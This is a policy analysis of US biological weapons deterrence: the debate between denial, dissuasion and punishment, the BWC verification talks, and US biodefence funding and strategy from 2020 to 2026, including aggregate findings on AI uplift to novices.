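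Mauroni is right that punishment has to stay, and the two sides disagree less on that point than they seem to. They differ over which strategy should come first and whether punishment should include nuclear weapons. History does little to settle either question. By Mauroni's account, nuclear retaliation was an option in 1991, when American forces were preparing to fight Iraq. Iraq had bombs filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin and didn't use them, but it may have held back because the bombs were poor weapons. They were designed for chemical agents, and the explosion would have destroyed most of the biological agent.

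Mauroni has since criticized what he sees as a mistaken focus on future weapons. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a chemical choking agent, in Ukraine. They also say Washington has lost expertise. For example, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019, and a conference series that brought policy and technical staff together ended after 2023. This loss is a problem for denial as much as for punishment, because both strategies need people who can judge what an adversary believes.

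### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley: stop the weapon being built

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks that denial could encourage the spread of biological weapons and favours dissuasion instead. Her chapter on the subject appears in a book that NTI launched at a BWC meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to the Schar School's *Are We Fighting the Wrong Battle in the War of Bioweapons?* (2024). An earlier article, whose abstract appears in the Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, called existing biodefence "more persuasive than dissuasive".

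Her chapter sets five conditions for a credible denial strategy:

- surveillance that can detect and characterise an agent rapidly
- a public health system that can cope with a long emergency
- a pharmaceutical industry that can adapt countermeasures quickly to the agent used
- good communication and coordination at every level of government
- support from the general public

She argues that COVID-19 showed all five were missing or weak, and that the slow response to H5N1 influenza in dairy cows suggested little had changed. Officials said industry could make 125 million doses of a bird flu vaccine within 130 days. Each person would need two doses, so this supply would protect 62.5 million people, less than a fifth of the population.

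The conditions also depend on one another. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding in an attack, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The Pentagon controls most of what matters in missile defence, but in biodefence states, companies and ordinary people can each cause a failure, and an enemy can use disinformation to encourage them to do so.

Parthemore and Weber partly answer this, because they admit that the response to COVID-19 failed and want to repair it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants better surveillance and response too, provided a civilian agency such as the Department of Health and Human Services is in charge. The five conditions are therefore a strong argument against announcing a denial strategy before the defences work, because an adversary that caught the United States bluffing would raise its estimate of p. The conditions are a much weaker argument against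 building the defences.

### How hard is it to make a biological weapon?

The case for dissuasion rests on the difficulty of working with living organisms, which are fragile and unpredictable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people learn to handle them through years of practice, and that written instructions leave out much of what they need to know. Her examples come from real programmes:

| Programme | Effort | Result |
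|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, no missile that could deliver the agents |
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, billions of dollars | Working weapons from known agents, but no new engineered pathogens |
| Iraq | 1974 to 1996 | Large amounts of liquid agent that it couldn't deliver effectively |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 1990 to 1995 | Failure at every stage |

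Secrecy made the work harder because it kept people working on different stages from sharing what they had learned. Even Soviet virologists with smallpox experience needed five years and help from the weapon's original designers to develop a new production process.

The best reply available to CSR comes from Weber's experience with the Stepnogorsk factory, which showed that the Soviet Union did overcome these barriers. Dissuasion works best on small groups and on states that haven't started. It does little against a state with an established programme, which has already made the investment and learned the skills. Denial could still affect that state's decision to attack.

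The two strategies can work together, but their usual messages conflict. Advocates of biodefence tend to stress how easy to make and how dangerous the weapons have become. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that repeated warnings from the group's enemies had drawn its attention to such weapons. A government could avoid this by telling potential attackers that the weapons are hard to make and would probably fail.

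New technology may be lowering the barrier. Several recent studies have measured whether AI chatbots help people with little laboratory experience. The largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74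 to 2.62.

AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The study had results from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

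The two results seem to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since AI supplied knowledge but not skill. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, so some participants failed for reasons other than a lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security.

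None of these studies tested large-scale production or delivery, where Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo failed. They do show that the barrier isn't fixed. As AI advice improves, C falls and p rises for an attacker who lacks expertise, so dissuasion alone protects less.

### The risk of looking like a weapons programme

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warns about the Pentagon's involvement. Defensive research uses many of the same pathogens and methods as weapons research, so another government may mistake one for the other. The United States itself made this kind of mistake about Germany's intentions in the Second World War and Iraq's capabilities before the 2003 invasion. Russia has falsely claimed for years that American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states are a cover for weapons work. If the Pentagon ran a denial strategy through partner laboratories abroad, Russia would have more material for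 such claims.

Parthemore and Weber's article doesn't address this objection. The best answer is that Russia was making these claims well before the article was published, so dropping the language of deterrence wouldn't end them. Civilian management could still make the claims less convincing to other countries. The Pentagon has to protect its own troops in any case, but a health agency could lead disease surveillance abroad and publish the results. That would mean changing CSR's plan, which gives the Pentagon's partnership programme a central role.

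### The treaty talks

CSR wants stronger norms as well as better defences. Participants in the 2019 workshop feared that the taboo against weapons of mass destruction was weakening. They also discussed programmes modelled on Cooperative Threat Reduction, which might spread shared standards among scientists and make whistleblowing more likely. Both whistleblowers and inspectors would raise q.

The BWC still has no inspectors. Talks on a compliance protocol failed in 2001, four months before the review conference that Tucker describes in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*. The main objection to verification is still that peaceful and military biotechnology overlap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even poor inspections raise C in the payoff calculation, whether or not the inspectors find proof.

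In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. The Security Council rejected the charges, but they helped revive governments' discussion of verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. That December, the treaty's members set up a working group to develop new measures, possibly including legally binding ones (Mackby and Katakam 2023, *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*).

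The group came close to a partial agreement two years later. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, proposed one body to review scientific developments and another to support international cooperation, hoping that agreement on these would help with verification. The Council on Strategic Risks' *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025) blames a single country for undoing the year's progress on the final evening of negotiations. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) describes the chair's response the next day as the most furious speech its writer had seen in international diplomacy. The Council recommended strengthening the treaty by adding capabilities as members agreed on them. This is more realistic than waiting for a complete inspection system, but a science review body would do little by itself to expose a violator.

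By August 2026, with five days of negotiation left, the members had made progress on how the science body would report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they were still divided over transfer controls, with some countries wanting easier access to biological materials and technology and others wanting to keep the right to refuse transfers.

Those talks began in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the group to agree on a report that week, so that the treaty's review conference could adopt its recommendations in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification" among the subjects under discussion, which is far short of an inspection system. The report needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block it.

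## What US biodefence policy adopted, funded and cut

CSR's plan needs sequencing machines, vaccine plants and stockpiles, and most of the money for them has to come from the US federal budget. Each year the president requests an amount for every programme, and Congress decides how much to appropriate. In biodefence the two amounts have often been far apart, so a "cut" in the news may be a proposal that Congress later rejected. Budgets follow the fiscal year, which starts in October, so the 2022 budget covers October 2021 to September 2022.

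### What CSR asked for

In October 2020, CSR proposed that the next administration write a single White House strategy for biological, climate and nuclear threats, according to CSR's Center for Climate and Security.

By April 2021 the Council wanted the Pentagon to raise the budget of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program (CBDP) from less than $1.4 billion to at least $2 billion within a year, and later to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion a year. The first increase would have been a little over 40% and would have left the programme below its 2006 peak of $2.2 billion. Defense News wrongly called it a doubling. The later target was roughly five times the 2021 budget.

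CSR wanted to spend the money on drugs that use the same principle as mRNA vaccines, portable detectors that can identify any pathogen from its genetic material, joint work with other countries, and annual drills. Parthemore told Defense News that the sums were "small dollars for big DoD". Even $7 billion would have been less than 1% of the expected defence budget, so the Pentagon could afford the plan, but this doesn't show that the programme could spend five times as much money well.

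The same spring, Weber and Yong-Bee Lim, then a doctoral candidate in biodefence, made a broader proposal called "10 + 10 Over 10". It would give the Pentagon and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) $10 billion each a year for biodefence for ten years, according to the Pandora Report (2021). Weber and Lim argued that private companies would develop what the country needed only if government funding was large and stable. Weber and Teran (2021) later presented the plan as CSR's position.

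The total comes to $200 billion. The White House requested about $11 billion for biodefence across 16 departments and agencies in 2023, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), while CSR wanted nearly twice that for two departments.

### The cut that Congress refused

By contrast, President Biden's first budget, proposed in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, would have cut the Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP) by almost 45%, from $225 million to $124 million. BTRP helps about 30 countries secure their laboratories and detect outbreaks. Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts* reported that the Pentagon wanted to reduce the wider Cooperative Threat Reduction programme from $360 million to $240 million. BTRP accounted for $101 million of that $120 million reduction.

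The Pentagon explained the proposed cut by saying that Congress had given the programme a "one-time" increase in 2021. Roll Call's *Democrats to block Biden proposal to cut Pentagon pandemic warning system* (2021) found no sign that Congress had meant the increase to be temporary. Lawmakers had rejected an earlier cut proposed by the Trump administration and added a little money. In February 2020, days after the government declared a public health emergency over the coronavirus, a Pentagon budget document had justified that earlier cut more bluntly, describing the programme's targets as "low to near-zero probability threats". Officials wanted the money for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

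Congress overruled both presidents. These are the figures in Roll Call's *Congress rejects Biden's proposed cut to biosafety program* (2022) and Roll Call's *Congress trims funding for Pentagon chem-bio programs* (2023):

| Fiscal year | President's request for the BTRP | Congress appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $127 million (Trump) | $225 million |
| 2022 | $124 million (Biden) | $229 million |
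| 2023 | $225 million (Biden) | $235 million |

Congress increased the programme's 2022 budget two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though Russian officials were claiming that the programme's laboratories there made weapons. The Pentagon had built two of these laboratories, both at the safety level required for diseases such as HIV.

Weber and Teran complained in 2021 that Biden had not reversed Trump-era cuts to the Pentagon's biodefence, including a one-third reduction in the BTRP. This fairly describes what the two administrations requested, but the programme's actual funding rose from $203 million in 2020 to $235 million in 2023. That was an increase of about 16% before inflation, whereas Weber wanted funding to roughly double.

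### New strategies and modest budgets

The Biden administration was more willing to adopt CSR's aims than the budget figures CSR proposed. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) set out a vision of a world free from catastrophic biological incidents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It covered only biological threats, whereas CSR had proposed a combined strategy in 2020.

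The president also requested $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, and NTI urged Congress to authorise the money. The request averaged $17.6 billion a year, while "10 + 10 Over 10" proposed $20 billion a year for ten years. No other request by the administration came as close to what CSR wanted.

The Pentagon published its first Biodefense Posture Review in August 2023, 21 months after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered it. The review set up a Biodefense Council to coordinate the department's many offices. When the officials in charge presented the review at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Assistant Secretary Deborah Rosenblum said the reforms should produce a force that "deters the use of bioweapons" (CSIS transcript, *The Department of Defense's Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review*, 2023). This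 was a gain for CSR, which had asked the Pentagon to write deterrence into its strategies. But Rosenblum put most emphasis on troops who could keep fighting through an outbreak, the older goal that Parthemore and Weber thought too modest. Defense One's *As DOD steps up response to bioweapon threat, China plays complicated role* (2023) pointed to another difficulty, since officials wanted to deter China from pursuing biological weapons while working with it on emerging diseases.

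The Pentagon requested $812 million to go with the review. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS, who hosted the launch, called this "a bit of a down payment".

Funding for the CBDP had not reached CSR's first target. For 2023 the president requested $1.32 billion in the budget lines bearing the programme's name, and Congress appropriated $1.26 billion. Even if Congress had later granted the whole $812 million and the Pentagon had spent all of it on the CBDP, the programme would have had about $2.1 billion, roughly what CSR had wanted by 2022. The president's request for 2024 included just over $1 billion for chemical and biological defence, according to Shephard Media's *Is the US prepared to deter biological threats*.

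Appropriators said they trimmed the 2023 request because the Pentagon was awarding some contracts too slowly and had asked for other money too early or in excessive amounts. Weber partly agreed, writing in an opinion article for The Hill that the Pentagon had "consistently underfunded and under-executed" the programme. An office that struggles to place contracts on a budget of $1.3 billion would need years to use $7 billion properly. David Lasseter, who oversaw related policy at the Pentagon under Trump, suggested about $3 billion, which looks more realistic as a next step.

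Weber also saw it as a problem that military leaders generally think HHS should pay for medical and laboratory work. He called it "negligence" to spend only a quarter of 1% of the Pentagon's budget on the mission.

CSR began tracking biodefence spending in December 2023. In *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*, Regan (2023) described the project as a way to make total federal investment in biodefence transparent. In its *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), CSR credited the government with starting to move towards methods that work against any pathogen and with requiring annual exercises on biological risks. CSR had requested both in 2021, and both were much cheaper than a fivefold budget increase.

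### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 estimate

Early in 2025 the second Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many federal biodefence programmes (Leader's Edge, 2025). CSIS's *A New Era in Health Security* lists extensive cuts to staff and funding at HHS, the closure of the US foreign aid agency USAID, and withdrawal from the World Health Organization. The loss of foreign aid weakens CSR's proposed detection network, because many of the countries the network would have to cover rely on outside money for their laboratories.

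In March 2025 the Pentagon told the agencies responsible for deterring biological and chemical threats to assess possible cuts to staff and funding, ranging from 25% to complete dismantling. Lawfare warned that this might lead to the end of the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, but a year later the Pentagon still included the programme in its plans.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner defended the administration, arguing that reorganising HHS had improved preparedness by focusing the CDC on deadly pathogens and making the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) the backbone of civilian biodefence. ASPR is the HHS agency that develops and stockpiles medical countermeasures for emergencies.

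ASPR's own figures make that claim hard to accept. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) shows that BARDA, its development arm, received $2.15 billion in 2025, while the president requested $1.78 billion for 2026. The Strategic National Stockpile received $980 million in 2025, and the request for 2026 was $750 million. Together, the requests would have cut the supposed backbone by about 19%. An increase for research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept the HHS total for countermeasures at $6.7 billion.

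The same document, released in July 2026, estimates that HHS needs $66.9 billion for countermeasures between 2025 and 2029. If funding stays at the level requested for 2026, the shortfall will be $33.5 billion:

| HHS agency or programme | Estimated need, 2025–2029 | Funding at the level requested for 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (advanced development) | $37.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
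| Strategic National Stockpile | $8.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| NIH (research) | $17.1 billion | $16.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| CDC | $3.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | None |

More than 80% of the funding gap is at BARDA, which takes promising products through late trials, approval and large-scale manufacture. Research is almost fully funded by comparison. CSR's plan is most vulnerable at the BARDA stage, which was also the slowest for the COVID-19 vaccines. ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if there aren't enough funds to buy them for the stockpile, which would waste the money already spent on developing them.

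The $66.9 billion is an estimate of need, not a budget request or an appropriation. ASPR says its officials assessed the need without regard to competing priorities. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* gave a figure of $53.5 billion, which is the part of the same estimate that covers 2027 to 2029. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document lacked a cohesive plan, and that the agencies would find it hard to set priorities if Congress gave them less.

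An earlier edition, covering 2023 to 2027, put the gap at $46.4 billion, according to ASPR. Funding has fallen short of the need under both parties.

"10 + 10 Over 10" would have given HHS $10 billion a year for all its biodefence work. CSR's figure looked extravagant beside actual budgets in 2021, but ASPR now estimates that countermeasures alone need an average of $13.4 billion a year.

### The Pentagon's deterrence framework

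While civilian budgets were under pressure, the Pentagon returned to deterrence. Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for a study at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution for senior officers and officials. *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), which drew on interviews and two expert workshops in 2025, found that the United States still "lacks a holistic BW deterrence strategy" and had not fully communicated one to adversaries. Parthemore and Weber had made much the same complaint in 2021.

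Robert Kadlec presented it on 12 March 2026 to more than 100 senior officials. Kadlec, who took part in CSR's 2019 workshop as a health official, is now the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The framework has three parts, as described by Tune (2026), in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*:

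- **Prepare and mitigate:** train American and partner forces, and give them better disease surveillance.
- **Threat reduction:** use Cooperative Threat Reduction to keep pathogens and expertise away from adversaries, and protect sensitive data from hackers.
- **Attribute and hold accountable:** use AI and cooperation between agencies to identify whoever carried out an attack.

Officials at the event discussed a "denial defense" coordinated across government, which is very close to CSR's idea. The main addition is an emphasis on accountability. Kadlec threatened punishment, saying that people who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) says that "credibility" includes the technical ability to trace an attack, and that "communication" includes telling adversaries that the United States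 can both deny them the benefits of an attack and respond to it.

The addition works better than CSR's version against small, disguised attacks, which good vaccines do little to deter. But AI may not be able to identify an attacker reliably enough to justify retaliation, and a wrong accusation could start a war.

The framework is a study, not official policy, but Tune reports that it prepared the ground for an update to the Biodefense Posture Review. It covers only part of what denial requires. The military plans to deliver detection tools and countermeasures to its forces in the Indo-Pacific first, but American civilians depend on the HHS programmes with the $33.5 billion gap. An adversary could take that gap into account when judging whether an attack on a city would fail.

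Diane DiEuliis, a co-author of the framework, thinks that denial is necessary but too weak by itself. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, object that it is reactive, because an attacker can do serious damage before the defences take effect. Cheaper biotechnology also increases the number of possible attackers. They want to add two kinds of pressure:

- **Disruption** interferes with a weapons programme through intelligence work, export controls, sanctions or cyber operations.
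- **Diminishment** reduces a country's capacity over time, for example by limiting its access to special reagents, high-containment equipment, advanced sequencing machines and foreign training.

The objection about delay is sound. The claim that denial is reactive is less convincing, because denial is meant to affect the attacker's decision before any release, even though the defences operate afterwards.

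Diminishment also conflicts with CSR's plan for a global warning network, which needs sequencing machines and trained scientists in as many countries as possible. DiEuliis and Giordano accept that such restrictions could hold back useful research or drive weapons work further into hiding. Controls limited to known weapons programmes would avoid most of this damage, whereas controls on a country's whole biotechnology sector would leave gaps in the network.

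### Ending the danger or managing it

American officials and advisers also disagree about what success would look like. The 2022 strategy envisaged a world without biological catastrophes of any origin. After a 2026 workshop, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded more cautiously that the United States must "learn to accept some bio-insecurities" and manage technological risks instead of trying to eliminate them (CGSR 2026). It also wants deterrence designed for particular attackers and types of attack.

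CSR's position on biological weapons is closer to CGSR's than the word "obsolete" suggests, because Parthemore and Weber accept that small attacks could still happen. The main conflict is over Weber's claim that pandemics are completely preventable.

The choice also affects budgets, because a moonshot can justify ten years of heavy spending by promising an end point, while managing a risk costs money indefinitely. ASPR's accounts look much more like risk management, since antibiotics and antivirals in the stockpile expire and new pathogens require new products. A ten-year programme could build the system CSR wants, but Congress would have to keep funding it afterwards.

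### How much of this was CSR's doing

The US government adopted several measures that CSR had asked for, but there is little evidence that it did so because of CSR. Kadlec is the clearest personal link, and he already held his views before 2019. During the Obama presidency, he argued in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that the country needed a robust defence in case offence and diplomacy failed.

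Most of the documented influence on the 2023 review came from organisations other than CSR. Rosenblum said that discussions hosted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and MIT Lincoln Laboratory were "instrumental" in its early stages. Rosenblum had been executive vice president of NTI, and Richard Johnson, who helped to lead the review, had also worked there. Parthemore, Weber and Mallory Stewart moved in the other direction, from government to CSR.

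Open Philanthropy, CSR's main known funder, also supported a Johns Hopkins meeting on the review, where suggestions included using the Pentagon's communications to dissuade other countries from developing biological weapons (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). When several groups make similar recommendations to the same officials, it is hard to tell whose advice influenced them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *America's Ability to Manage Biological Crises Improves* (2022) welcomed the 2022 strategy as reflecting many of the Commission's priorities, and the strategy also reflected many of CSR's.

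Congress's defence of the BTRP isn't conclusive evidence of Weber's influence either. He publicly supported the programme, but members of both parties had their own reason to protect it, because a laboratory it funded in Thailand had found the first coronavirus case outside China.
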